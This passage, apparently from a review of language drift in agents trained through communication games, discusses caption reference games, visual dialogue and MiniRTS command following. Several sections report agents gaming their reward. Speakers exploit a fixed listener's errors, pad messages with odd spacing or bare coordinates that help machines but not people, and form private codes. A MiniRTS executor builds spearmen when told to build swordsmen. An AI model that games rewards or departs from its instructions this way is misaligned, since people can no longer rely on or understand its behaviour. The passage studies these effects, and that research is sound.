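The translation experiments judged the agents' English mostly with automatic scores. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) tested the messages on people instead. A speaker describes one of two similar pictures, and a person who sees both tries to pick the one described. The person will often choose the wrong picture if a word has lost its ordinary meaning or if the description fits both.

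### Two scenes that look alike

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 computer-made images, many showing two children called Mike and Jenny. Each image has about six human captions. The researchers preferred these images to photographs because people's captions of a photo tend to repeat one aspect of it. The captions for one Abstract Scenes image include "Jenny is scared of the bear" and "Jenny and Mike sit by a fire", so a speaker has to choose what to mention.

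The researchers made 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult pairs from test images that the agents hadn't trained on. The two scenes in a difficult pair are more alike. They first had two people play, and the speaker could send only existing captions of the target. On difficult pairs, the listener chose correctly 81% of the time when the speaker sent a random caption without seeing the other picture, and 97% of the time when the speaker saw both pictures and chose a caption that distinguished the target. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but the gap shows what a speaker can gain from reward, because even one that imitated human captions perfectly would still have to learn which true description to use.

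### Ways to teach the speaker

The plain captioner learns by imitation to describe a single picture and does not receive the other one as input. It generates a caption either by choosing the most probable word at each step or by sampling 20 captions and keeping the most probable one.

Reward fine-tuning starts from this captioner and updates its parameters with REINFORCE. The reward is 1 if the listener chooses correctly and −1 if not. One version adds a KL penalty. The captioner takes one picture as input, so the speaker still sees only the target. It can learn what kinds of detail usually help, but it can't tailor its message to a particular pair of pictures.

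In the supervised multitask objective, the game loss always has a weight of 1, and the imitation loss has a weight of 0.1 in one version and 1 in the other.

The researchers' own method, reranking, leaves the captioner frozen. The captioner writes 20 candidate captions for the target, and a small second network that sees both pictures chooses one. Reward updates change only this second network. The later negotiation agents similarly separated strategy from wording, but in reranking the second network chooses between whole sentences.

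In the "noisy channel" version, the probability of choosing candidate *s* is

$$\pi(s) \propto p(t \mid s, u)\; p(s \mid u_t)$$

where *t* is the target, *u* is the pair of pictures and *u*ₜ is the target picture alone. The second factor is the captioner's own probability for the sentence. The first is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading it, which it learns from the reward.

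Suppose the captioner gives "Mike is wearing a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "Jenny is holding a pie" 0.4. If Mike wears a hat in both pictures, the first factor for the hat sentence is 0.5. If Jenny holds a pie only in the target picture, the first factor for the pie sentence might be 0.95. The products are 0.30 for the hat sentence and 0.38 for the pie sentence, so the speaker is now more likely to choose the pie sentence, with a probability of 56%.

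The other version, a "product of experts", scores each sentence directly against the combined pictures and multiplies that score by the captioner's probability raised to a power λ. When λ is 0, the captioner supplies the candidates but doesn't otherwise affect the choice.

### What people understood

The table gives the percentage of correct choices on difficult pairs. All the trained speakers learned with a joint listener. The fixed listener, which had learned beforehand from human captions, served only as a test here.

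| Speaker | Its joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human captions | 98 | – | 50 |
| Captioner, most probable words | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Captioner, best of 20 samples | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| Reward fine-tuning | 82 | 63 | 62 |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 79 | 77 | 69 |
| Multitask, imitation weight 0.1 | 94 | 71 | 71 |
| Multitask, imitation weight 1 | 90 | 69 | 69 |
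| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92 | 81 | 81 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91 | 83 | 78 |
| Noisy channel | 83 | 84 | 86 |
| Human caption, random | 74 | 72 | 81 |
| Human caption, chosen by rule | 73 | 82 | 87 |

The rule in the last row picks the target caption that shares the fewest words with the other picture's captions.

The multitask speakers trained on human captions throughout, and they learned from the game to do very well with their own partners. But people understood them less well than they understood the captioner that had never played the game. The fixed listener did no better than people. The speakers' gains from the game depended on the partner they had trained with.

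The gap was widest for the reward-only speaker, which succeeded almost every time with its partner but only about half the time with people. Reward fine-tuning without the KL penalty also damaged the language badly. For one camping scene, the speaker produced "it is camping" followed by many repetitions of "camping". Adding the penalty made the sentences readable and raised human accuracy by 7 points, but accuracy was still 9 points lower than with the captioner.

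Each human score is based on 400 judgements. To keep people from learning one model's habits, the researchers mixed the output of similar speakers and collected the judgements in three sessions. One covered the captioners and rerankers, another covered the multitask and fine-tuned speakers, and the last covered everything that used human-written captions. The multitask speakers were judged in a different session from the captioner that outscored them, so differences between the sessions could account for part of the gap.

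The significance test compares each speaker with the captioner that takes the most probable words, at a threshold of 0.005. Of the trained speakers that wrote their own messages, only the noisy-channel reranker did significantly better. Lazaridou and colleagues don't report whether the multitask speakers did significantly worse. If the 400 judgements are independent, the standard error of the difference between two speakers is about 3 points, so the multitask deficits of 7 and 9 points are probably real. The 2-point difference between the two imitation weights and the 3-point lead of the better product-of-experts speaker over the captioner could easily be due to chance.

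### More imitation, but no better understood

As expected, raising the imitation weight from 0.1 to 1 made the messages more human by the study's measure of semantic drift, the log-probability of the message given the target picture.

| Speaker | Log-probability of the text alone | Log-probability given the picture | Content words shared with human captions | Correct choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
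| Multitask, weight 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 78% | 71% |
| Multitask, weight 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 63% | 69% |
| Captioner, most probable words | −8.63 | −7.72 | 73% | 78% |
| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 76% | 86% |

The improvement from −19.67 to −10.64 means a typical message became about 8,000 times more probable given the picture, but people were no better at choosing the right scene.

Most of the improvement seems to come from grammar, since the probability of the text without any picture rose by 7.4 points, compared with 9.0 for the full improvement. The difference between the two scores roughly measures how much the picture helps to predict the message. It is 0.9 for the captioner and 1.4 for the noisy-channel speaker, but about 0 for the multitask speaker with the higher weight, whose messages are plausible English but have little to do with the picture by this measure. The measure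 is rough because the scores come from two separate models, and it gives absurd results for badly broken text.

The share of content words that also appear in the human captions even fell, from 78% to 63%. With the lower weight, the speaker described the camping scene as "mike is jenny on the the tent". With the higher weight, it wrote "mike is sitting on the ground". The second is a much better sentence, but it leaves out Jenny and the tent. People plausibly gained about as much from the better sentences as they lost from the missing content, although the study doesn't test this directly.

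Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that the higher weight limited both structural and semantic drift. The log-probabilities support this conclusion, but the word overlap is evidence against it for semantic drift. A weight far above 1 would presumably bring the speaker back to the captioner's 78%, since imitation would dominate its training. It is harder to find a setting where human listeners also benefit from the game, and neither weight in this study achieved that.

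Reranking did, probably in large part because the captioner was frozen. Reward updates can't make a frozen captioner more likely to write "tent" for a tree, but the reranker can still choose a bad candidate. For the camping scene, a product-of-experts speaker sent "the tent is in the tree", which the researchers describe as a shift in the meaning of "tree" towards "ground". The captioner must have produced that sentence by itself, and the reranker learned to favour it. Freezing the captioner therefore limits the available errors but doesn't stop the agents from using one of them as a signal.

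### A private code made of human captions

To test whether agents can drift even when every sentence is good English and true of the target, the researchers removed the captioner and had the product-of-experts reranker choose among up to five human-written captions for each target picture. They then used the reward to train more and more parts of the two agents, including their image-recognition networks (ResNets).

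| Parts that learn from the game | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% |
| Reranker and the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 96% | 88% |

As the agents got better with each other, human listeners did worse. Neither structural nor semantic drift can explain this, because the reward could change only which caption the speaker chose for each pair of pictures, not the captions themselves.

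In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had given the sentence an extra meaning, such as "Mike has a yellow hat" or even that the target was the darker picture, but they didn't test which it was. Five captions are more than enough for such a code, since the listener needs only one yes-or-no fact to tell two pictures apart. The agents could, for example, mention hats when the target is the darker picture and Jenny when it is the lighter one.

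The gap between the joint listener and people may have widened partly because the listener's image network keeps learning and gets better at recognising images. That wouldn't lower human accuracy, so the drop in human accuracy from 92% to 88% is better evidence of a private understanding. The drop is small, and the paper doesn't give the number of judgements behind it. With 400 per condition, it would be slightly less than two standard errors. People still did better than the 81% they managed with random captions, so in this experiment the private understanding removed only part of the benefit of a well-chosen caption.

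### When the listener can't adapt

A speaker and listener can develop a private understanding only if both learn, so an obvious remedy is to stop the listener from learning. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of the speakers, using the fixed listener to provide the reward. This listener had been trained on human captions chosen by the word-overlap rule, and its success had significantly predicted human success in the earlier tests.

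| Speaker | People, after training with joint listener | People, after training with fixed listener | Fixed listener, after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Multitask, weight 0.1 | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Noisy channel | 86% | 87% | 88% |

The fixed listener raised scores by 6 points for reward fine-tuning and 5 for the product of experts. The noisy-channel speaker had little room to improve and hardly changed. The researchers say the weaker models improved, but the fixed listener did not measurably help the multitask speaker, whose score with people fell by 3 points, within the margin of error.

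The last column shows why a fixed listener is only a partial remedy. After joint training, the fixed listener and people both understood the multitask speaker 71% of the time. When the fixed listener supplied the reward, its score rose to 80%, but people's score didn't improve. The speaker had found messages that worked on this network. A fixed listener can't adopt new word meanings during training, but the speaker can still learn to exploit its mistakes. Its score is also a less reliable test of the language once the speaker has trained on it.

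A better fixed listener can help much more. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs to match pictures and text. The captioner was rewarded when CLIP could use its caption to find the right photo among 100, and it saw no human captions during this stage. People then had to find a photo among ten similar ones, with 500 sets for each type of caption. They succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original captioner, 47.6% with the tuned one, and 42.8% with the photos' own captions, which came from web pages.

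The tuned captions were less like those web captions, and BLEU fell from 7.3 to 3.9. Moving away from the human text was mostly an improvement here. A web caption such as "digital art selected for the #" contains little information about the picture, whereas the tuned model produced "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Passing the human test still doesn't guarantee that a description is true. One tuned caption wrongly described a cartoon figure as a bird, but it also included a pink nose, which was enough for the person to find it.

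Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, repeated this kind of training with Molmo, a seven-billion-parameter model that can read text and images. The speaker describes an object in a photo, and a listener has to point to it. Human listeners found the object 75.2% of the time before the speaker was trained, and 86.0% after it was trained for success with a fixed copy of Molmo. With descriptions written by people, they found it 92.5% of the time. The trained speaker's descriptions averaged 18 words, compared with 3.4 for people's.

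Other rewards from the same listener produced misleading gains. One rewarded the speaker for each word that brought the listener's guess closer to the object. This raised the accuracy of a separate machine listener, Qwen, from 45.7% to 52.1%, but human accuracy fell from 75.2% to 73.9%. More than half of this speaker's messages contained double spaces, and some had spaces inside words. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra symbols gave the listener more chances to work out the answer. Under another reward, the speaker occasionally sent bare coordinates, which Molmo had learned to process but people can't easily use. All of these speakers were trained with a KL penalty. When the researchers removed it for one speaker, its messages shrank to one or two tokens.

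They also tried to make the listener more human by training it to predict where people look as they hear each word. The most successful speaker trained with such a listener reached 80.0% accuracy with people, using 9.5 words on average. It was less accurate than the speaker rewarded only for success, but its descriptions were much shorter.

Human examples were surprisingly effective in this task. With Qwen as the listener, a speaker trained to imitate about 90 human descriptions scored 60.3%, higher than any speaker trained with the gaze listener in the main comparison. Further training with either of two gaze rewards lowered the score, to 55.2% with one and 59.5% with the other. Wright and Suhr didn't test these imitation-trained speakers on people, who might rank them differently.

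Private understandings can be useful if the person helps to form them. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a speaker model for games in which the same four pictures recur. Its training partner was a separate listener model that had learned from human captions, and training favoured the shortest message that succeeded. Over a game with a person, the speaker's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter, while the person's success rose by 16%. When the researchers rewarded only success, messages became 7% longer over a game.

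The speaker's parameters no longer change during these games. The speaker shortens descriptions that the person has already seen, and the person learns after every guess which picture was right. A listener who receives "Mike has a hat" from Lazaridou and colleagues' speaker has no such history to use, because the message gained its extra meaning during the agents' training.

### Visual dialogue with human partners

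In visual dialogue, the listener can ask what the speaker meant, which a single caption doesn't allow. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to talk about a photo that only one of them can see. The questioner starts with a short caption and asks ten questions. After each answer, it predicts the photo's visual features, and both agents earn a reward if the prediction has moved closer to the actual features.

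The agents first imitated human dialogues from the training part of VisDial, a dataset of conversations about 68,000 photos. The researchers then trained the agents with imitation for the first nine rounds of each dialogue and with reward updates for the tenth. They switched one more round to reward updates on each further pass through the data, until no imitation remained. Among about 9,500 photos, the resulting pair ranked the right one more than 3 percentile points higher than the pair trained only by imitation did.

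To check that the language was still English, Das and colleagues had people read the agents' dialogues and guess the photo from a set of 16. The right photo's average rank improved from 3.70 to 2.73, where 1 is a correct first guess. People could evidently understand the dialogues, but they didn't take part in them.

In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) had people take the questioner's role. A person saw a pool of similar photos and a caption, asked the answering agent nine questions, and then clicked on photos until they found the right one. Each participant played ten games with a single agent, to limit how well they could learn its patterns, and earned a bonus for good guesses. Twenty-eight people completed all ten games with the imitation-trained answerer and 28 with the one that had also trained by self-play,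 for a total of 560 games.

| Questioner | Imitation-trained answerer | Self-play answerer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitation-trained agent | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Self-play agent | 4.7 | 4.7 |

People needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the imitation-trained answerer and 7.19 with the self-play one (fewer is better), but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.44). They also rated the two answerers about equally for accuracy, fluency, detail and three other qualities.

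Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress between machines doesn't seem to predict progress with people. Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion. The machine pairs improved mainly because of the self-play questioner, and changing the answerer made little difference. In the human tests, people took over the questioner's role, so there was hardly any gain from the answerer to carry over.

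This would also explain why people did better in the earlier study, where the dialogues they read included the self-play agent's questions. Das and colleagues observed that this agent had learned to ask about things its partner was good at answering, which doesn't help people who ask their own questions. The lack of improvement is also not good evidence that the answerer's words had changed their meaning, because people should then have done clearly worse with it than with the imitation-trained answerer.

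A better test would have people answer the self-play agent's questions, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues propose for future work. The questioner in *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020) first learns how to phrase a question from single human questions about images, then learns which question to ask through reward training. This is meant to help it adapt to new tasks with less drift.

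## One instruction follower shared by several instructors

In the caption game, people understood the agents best when part of the system stayed frozen. Jacob and colleagues instead let every agent keep learning. In their multi-instructor training, a single executor carries out English commands from several instructors that each play under different rules. These differences are meant to keep the executor's interpretation of the words from changing.

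The idea comes from human languages, in which word meanings stay fairly stable even as people use the words for new tasks. The paper also cites research linking larger populations and more frequent use to slower loss of words.

### How one agent's errors spread to the other

Jacob and colleagues start with the two-button game. Its expected reward is *sl* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *l*), where *s* and *l* are the probabilities that the instructor and the executor use a word in its English sense.

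Training moves each parameter in the direction that raises the reward. The slope of the reward is 2(*l* − ½) with respect to *s* and 2(*s* − ½) with respect to *l*. Jacob and colleagues halve the reward, which only slows learning down, and treat training as a smooth process without random noise. That gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = l-\tfrac12, \qquad \frac{dl}{dt} = s-\tfrac12$$

So which way an agent changes depends entirely on its partner. Even an executor with excellent English will move away from it if the instructor uses the wrong word more than half the time, because interpreting the words with their meanings swapped then wins more often.

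Adding the two equations shows that *s* + *l* − 1 grows exponentially and keeps its initial sign. Subtracting them shows that the difference between the agents shrinks. The agents end up speaking English if their starting values sum to more than 1, and using the swapped code if the sum is less than 1.

Suppose the executor starts at 0.8 and the instructor at 0.1, for a sum of 0.9. The executor's value over time is

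$$l(t) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(0.7\,e^{-t} - 0.1\,e^{t}\right)$$

It falls to one half when *e*²ᵗ = 7, at about *t* = 0.97. By then the instructor, which has been learning English from the executor, has only risen from 0.1 to 0.24. Both get worse from then on, and the swap is complete by about *t* = 2.4. The swapped meanings prevail because the instructor started further below one half (0.4) than the executor started above it (0.3).

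In this model, an executor that starts above one half can drift only if the instructor starts below it, meaning the instructor already uses the wrong word more often than the right one. If both start above one half, they always settle on English. Imitation should get both agents above one half for common words, so drift is mainly a risk for words that imitation taught badly. In real training, random noise could also push an agent below one half, or the game could reward the wrong meaning more than the right one.

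### A second game with the opposite reward

Now add a game in which a triangle calls for the blue button and a square for the red one. This game has its own instructor, but the executor is the same and has only the word to go on. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the probabilities that the two instructors say "red" for a triangle and "blue" for a square. English usage means *s*₁ = 1 in the original game and *s*₂ = 0 in the new one. Averaging the rewards of the two games gives

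$$\frac{ds_1}{dt} = \tfrac12\left(l-\tfrac12\right), \quad \frac{ds_2}{dt} = -\tfrac12\left(l-\tfrac12\right), \quad \frac{dl}{dt} = \tfrac12\,(s_1 - s_2)$$

Suppose both instructors start at 0.1, so each says "blue" for a triangle 90% of the time. That word is wrong in the original game, where it pulls the executor towards the swapped code, but right in the new game, where it pulls the executor equally towards English. The two effects cancel, so the executor initially stays at 0.8.

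The instructors do start to change, because the executor already understands English most of the time. In the original game it pays to say "red" for a triangle more often, and in the new game it pays to say it less often. As *s*₁ rises and *s*₂ falls, their difference becomes positive and the executor's English improves. Until one of the probabilities reaches its limit, the executor follows

$$l(t) = \tfrac12 + 0.3\cosh\left(t/\sqrt2\right)$$

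The hyperbolic cosine equals 1 at the start and then grows, so the executor never falls below 0.8. The table compares the two cases.

| Time | Instructor, one game | Executor, one game | Executor, two games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1.75 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Jacob and colleagues prove more generally that, with two opposed games and instructors that start out the same, any executor that starts above one half ends up with the English meanings, however bad the instructors were at first.

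### What the proof assumes

Each agent has a single parameter, so an executor that misreads "red" 20% of the time must also misread "blue" 20% of the time, and it can't ignore the words and always push the same button. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that this builds in the assumption that different words should trigger different actions, and they leave more complex agents to future work.

The proof also needs the instructors to start from the same value. If *s*₁ starts at 0.1 and *s*₂ at 0.9, each instructor mostly uses the wrong word for its own game. Both then pull the executor towards the swapped code, and even an executor at 0.8 drifts. In their larger experiment, the researchers copied the instructors from one pretrained model, so the condition held at the start of training.

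The instructors' errors cancel only if their rewards are exactly opposed. Two instructors that started at 0.1 and played the same game would shift the executor in the same direction.

Finally, the executor has to start above one half. If it starts at 0.2, it settles on the wrong meaning under the same equations. In the single game, an instructor that started at 0.9 could have corrected this executor, since 0.2 and 0.9 sum to more than 1. With two opposed games and both instructors at 0.9, the instructors' corrections cancel out, as their errors do. Pretraining therefore has to supply the human meaning, because the extra game can only preserve it.

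### Commands for an army

To test whether any of this holds for real neural networks, Jacob and colleagues used MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The player sees only part of the map, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's town centre. Hu, Gong and colleagues had developed the game and collected human commands for it in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019).

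In each game, two people shared control of one side against a computer opponent. One wrote instructions but couldn't move any units. The other moved the units and tried to carry out the instructions, not to win. Hu and colleagues collected 5,392 games with 76,045 instructions, about 14 per game, and 50,669 of them were distinct. Examples include "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south". An instruction led to about seven actions on average.

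Models trained on these games benefited from the language instructions. The best pair of instructor and executor won 57.9% of games and lost 30.5% against a model that imitated the human actions without instructions.

Jacob and colleagues restricted the instructor to choosing from the 500 most frequent human instructions. This excludes structural drift because every message is an unaltered human command. The instructor can still change when it sends a command, and the executor can still change what it does in response. They tested the executor for drift.

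After imitation learning, the agents trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. They received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. Their opponents were simple programs that each built a set number of one kind of unit and attacked as soon as those units were ready.

The researchers created different tasks by changing how much damage each unit does to the others. Under the original rules, cavalry are especially effective against swordsmen, and only archers and dragons can hurt dragons. The variants reassign the original sets of damage multipliers among the units. For example, swordsmen and dragons swap multipliers in variant B, and swordsmen and spearmen swap them in variant C. An instructor that learns to ask for the most useful unit will therefore ask for different units in different variants.

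The main multitask executor trained on the original rules and variants B and C, with a separate copy of the pretrained instructor for each set of rules. These tasks conflict much less directly than the opposed button games. Archers have the same multipliers in B as in the original, and a command such as "send idle peasant to mine" presumably helps under any rules.

### Asking for swordsmen and getting spearmen

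The most direct test of meaning compares the unit a command names with the unit the executor builds. Jacob and colleagues sent random commands to each executor and kept the cases where the command said to create, build, train or make a named unit and the executor started training a unit of any kind. For each kind of unit requested, they tabulated the share of each kind built. If an executor always obeyed, all the nonzero entries would lie on the table's diagonal.

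The off-diagonal entries sum to 2.98 for the executor trained only on the original rules and 1.98 for the multitask executor, a reduction of a third. If the table covers all seven unit types in the game, the average share of wrong units falls from about 43% to 28%, so even the multitask executor often built a different unit from the one the command named.

It is hard to tell how much of this is drift, because some of the errors may predate self-play and the researchers report no figure for the imitation-trained executor. The commands were also random, so some may have been for units that the player couldn't produce at that moment. Both problems affect the two executors in much the same way, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either total.

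The meanings of some words changed more than others, and the clearest case is that the executor tended to build spearmen when told to build a "swordman". Jacob and colleagues suggest that spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game. An executor that builds them by mistake wins a little more often, and training then makes the mistake more common. (Swordsmen do extra damage to spearmen under the original rules, so the advantage must lie elsewhere, and the paper doesn't trace it.)

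Unlike in the button game, where English and the swapped code earn the same reward, the wrong meaning earns more here, so even two agents that start with good English could drift. The variants might help because the shared executor also has to serve an instructor whose swordsmen have the dragon's multipliers, and building spearmen instead of swordsmen probably loses that instructor games.

The table doesn't show whether the executor has changed the word's meaning or is disobeying the command. In the button game the executor receives only the word, but in MiniRTS it also sees the state of the game, and its reward depends on winning. It might still take "swordman" to mean a swordsman but build a spearman because that is the better move. One way to check would be to send commands such as "attack the swordman" and see whether the executor attacks spearmen. A person giving the order would get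 a similar result either way, but only a change of meaning would affect the word's other uses.

### Changing partners

Jacob and colleagues also paired each executor with instructors it hadn't trained with. One was the imitation-trained instructor, which never learned from reward and so should still use the commands roughly as people did. The others had learned from reward under variants D, E and F, which neither executor had played. The table gives the percentage of games won. "Triple" means three times as many training games.

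| Instructor | Single-task executor | Multitask executor | Single-task, triple | Multitask, triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, original rules | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| Imitation-trained, original rules | 48.4 | 60.7 | 59.2 | 67.2 |
| Loss from the change | 17.3 | 15.8 | 27.7 | 23.4 |
| Trained on variant D | 74.8 | 88.3 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| Trained on variant E | 57.5 | 72.9 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
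| Trained on variant F | 73.2 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 92.3 |

The multitask executor won more games with every unfamiliar instructor, and Jacob and colleagues take this as evidence that it drifted less. With the imitation-trained instructor, it won 60.7% of games, compared with 48.4%. After triple training, the figures were 67.2% and 59.2%.

But the multitask executor also won more with its own instructor, 76.5% compared with 65.7%. That 10.8-point lead grew to only 12.3 points with the imitation-trained instructor, so the multitask executor may just be better at fighting battles, which would help it with any partner.

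A better sign of private meanings is how far each executor's win rate drops when its partner changes. The single-task executor's fell by 17.3 points and the multitask executor's by 15.8. If each win rate comes from 2,000 games, the standard error of that 1.5-point difference is about 2 points, so it could easily be chance. After triple training, the drops are 27.7 and 23.4 points. That 4.3-point gap is more than two standard errors, though this ignores random variation between training runs.

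Even these losses reflect a change in strategy as well as drift. The imitation-trained instructor is a weaker strategist, since it won only 30.3% of games with the imitation-trained executor. Switching to it would lose games even if every word had kept its meaning. The comparison between executors also depends on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as a share of wins. The multitask executor kept 79% of its wins after the change and the single-task executor kept 74%, which makes multitask training look somewhat better than the difference in points does.

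The standard multitask executor played 15,000 games per set of rules, or 45,000 in all, so it is fairer to compare it with the single-task executor given triple training, which also played 45,000. When each plays with its own instructor, the single-task executor is ahead by 10.4 points. It is 1.5 points behind with the imitation-trained instructor, and 2.4 to 4.2 points behind with the instructors from variants D, E and F.

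This seems to be the study's best evidence that sharing an executor keeps it usable by others, because here the multitask executor isn't the stronger player with its own partner, but it isn't conclusive. The single-task executor's own instructor had also played three times as many games under the original rules, so the instructor probably accounts for part of that 10.4-point lead. The results for variants D, E and F are ambiguous because both the rules and the instructor were new, and an executor that has practised under three sets of rules may cope better with a fourth. With equal practice, the advantage with unfamiliar instructors is also much smaller than the 12 to 15 points in the standard comparison.

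Two checks show that the executor relies on the commands. On variant D, the multitask executor won 88.3% of games with the instructor trained for that variant, 41% with an instructor from a different variant, and 33.2% with random commands.

With the imitation-trained instructor, replacing the imitation-trained executor with the single-task one raised the win rate from 30.3% to 48.4%. The executor's gains in skill more than made up for any drift in word meanings during self-play.

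Sharing an executor can reduce performance on some variants. A second multitask executor was trained on variants G, H and J. With its own instructors, it did better than the single-task executors on G and J but worse on H, where it won 79.4% of games compared with 82.2%. With triple training, the gap on H grew to 7.9 points. Jacob and colleagues don't report drift tests for this executor.

### More partners for the same task

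Multi-instructor training gives the executor more tasks, partners and games at the same time. A control with three instructors that all play by the original rules would help to separate their effects, but Jacob and colleagues don't report one.

In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) had already tried more partners without changing the task. They used Das and colleagues' visual dialogue game, with the same gradual switch from imitation to reward. They argue that people stick to a common language because they have to talk to a whole community, and a private language for each acquaintance would be inefficient.

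They trained either one questioner with three answerers or three questioners with one answerer, and picked a pair at random for each batch of photos. All the agents started from the same models, which had been trained to imitate human dialogues.

The single pair's language broke down. In one example, the questioner asks "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answerer replies "you couldn't be late teens, his". The researchers had 61 people rank the dialogues from four training methods for 102 photos, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

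| Training | Question relevance | Question grammar | Answer relevance | Answer grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| One questioner, one answerer | 3.57 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| One questioner, three answerers | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

The single pair did far worse than the rest on every measure. The groups did about as well as the imitation-trained agents and kept the benefit of self-play. The imitation-trained questioner's guess about the photo got worse as the dialogue went on, while all the reward-trained questioners' guesses held steady.

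A second measure shows a similar recovery. When the agents ranked 100 possible answers to a question, the human answer's average rank was 5.3 after imitation, 7.1 after self-play in a single pair, and 5.5 or 5.6 after self-play in a group.

Fewer updates per agent can't fully explain why the groups drifted less. Each of the three answerers received only a third of the updates, but the questioner they shared received all of its updates, and people still ranked its questions far above those of the single pair. The same is true of the answerer that served three questioners. Slower-changing partners could still have made it easier for the shared agent to stay close to English.

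The rankings mostly measure structural drift. Relevance is some evidence about meaning, since the judges could see the photo, but a relevant answer can still use a word in an odd sense. The rankings also show only which dialogues were better, not how good they were. The single pair may also have been an unusually weak baseline, since self-play made the dialogues of Das and colleagues' pair more useful to people.

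The two-button analysis doesn't explain this result. Agarwal and colleagues' groups have one task and start from identical copies, so the three partners' errors should add up instead of cancelling. But real training has random noise, and three partners that learn from different conversations probably drift in different directions. A shared agent then gains little by adapting to habits that only one partner has. This would protect against accidental conventions, but not against a change like "swordman" to "spearman", which the reward encourages in every pair.

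### Later tests with new partners

Later studies have mostly added partners rather than tasks. None of those discussed here varies the number of tasks while keeping the number of partners fixed, so Jacob and colleagues' claim about multitask training still depends on their own experiment.

Swapping partners has become a common test. *From Grunts to Grammar* (2025) reports that agents that invented a language from scratch succeeded more than 95% of the time with the partner they trained with, but each failed when paired with a copy of itself. Each agent apparently spoke one language and understood another, like Lovering and Pavlick's agents. Sullivan and Koller find a related effect in reasoning models, which become less legible to each other when they start from the same base and train with different random seeds.

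Gupta and colleagues trained five speakers and five listeners in separate runs and tested every combination. Accuracy barely fell when the partners came from different runs, but it fell much more for agents trained with a fixed population. The separate runs all used the same kind of human captions, so success with a partner from another run could partly reflect shared training data.

*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) shows that a speaker can fail this test badly even when its listener never changes. The speaker had to tell the listener which of three pictures of coloured shapes to choose, and it learned only from the listener's choices. With a vocabulary of 15 relevant words, it succeeded in 90% of new games with its training listener and 80% with a separate one. With about 51,000 possible word pieces,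 it succeeded in 94% with the training listener but only 36% with the separate one, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Only 1% of what it wrote in that case came from the vocabulary for shapes and colours.

The listener had learned from proper descriptions, but it also responded to nonsense with high confidence, and the speaker learned to exploit this. Wang and colleagues averaged the outputs of up to 30 listeners trained on different data. These outputs were similar for ordinary descriptions but varied for nonsense, so nonsense no longer reliably earned a reward. With 30 listeners, the gap between training listeners and new listeners closed, and the share of relevant vocabulary rose to 48%. Imitating 30 listeners by randomly switching off parts of a single network didn't help.

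This speaker didn't start with human language, so its nonsense isn't strictly drift. The result still suggests that partners need to differ in what they have learned, because copies of one executor or instructor may share mistakes.

*Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2026) does start from human words and measures their meanings directly. The researchers first trained agents on about 12,400 cases in which a person used a single word to pick out one of three colours. The speaker then learned by reward with 1, 5 or 30 listeners, and the researchers repeated each condition ten times.

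They looked at the range of shades that each word covers. In human languages these ranges are roughly convex, meaning that if two shades are both "green", the shades between them are usually "green" too. Agents trained in a single pair tend to develop ranges with gaps and odd extensions. Training with more listeners made the ranges more convex but reduced the number of colour words the speaker used.

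Zhang and colleagues also measured semantic drift, as the distance between the agents' typical colour for a word and people's typical colour for it. They credit a different change, repeating examples of rare colour words during imitation, with reducing the drift. This fits the two-button analysis, where self-play can preserve a word only if it starts on the right side of one half.

The effect of more listeners is harder to interpret because the total amount of reward training stayed the same. With 30 listeners, each trained with the speaker for a single pass through the data. It had little time to move away from the human usage it had just learned, so it was close to a fixed listener.

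## Large language models trained through conversation games

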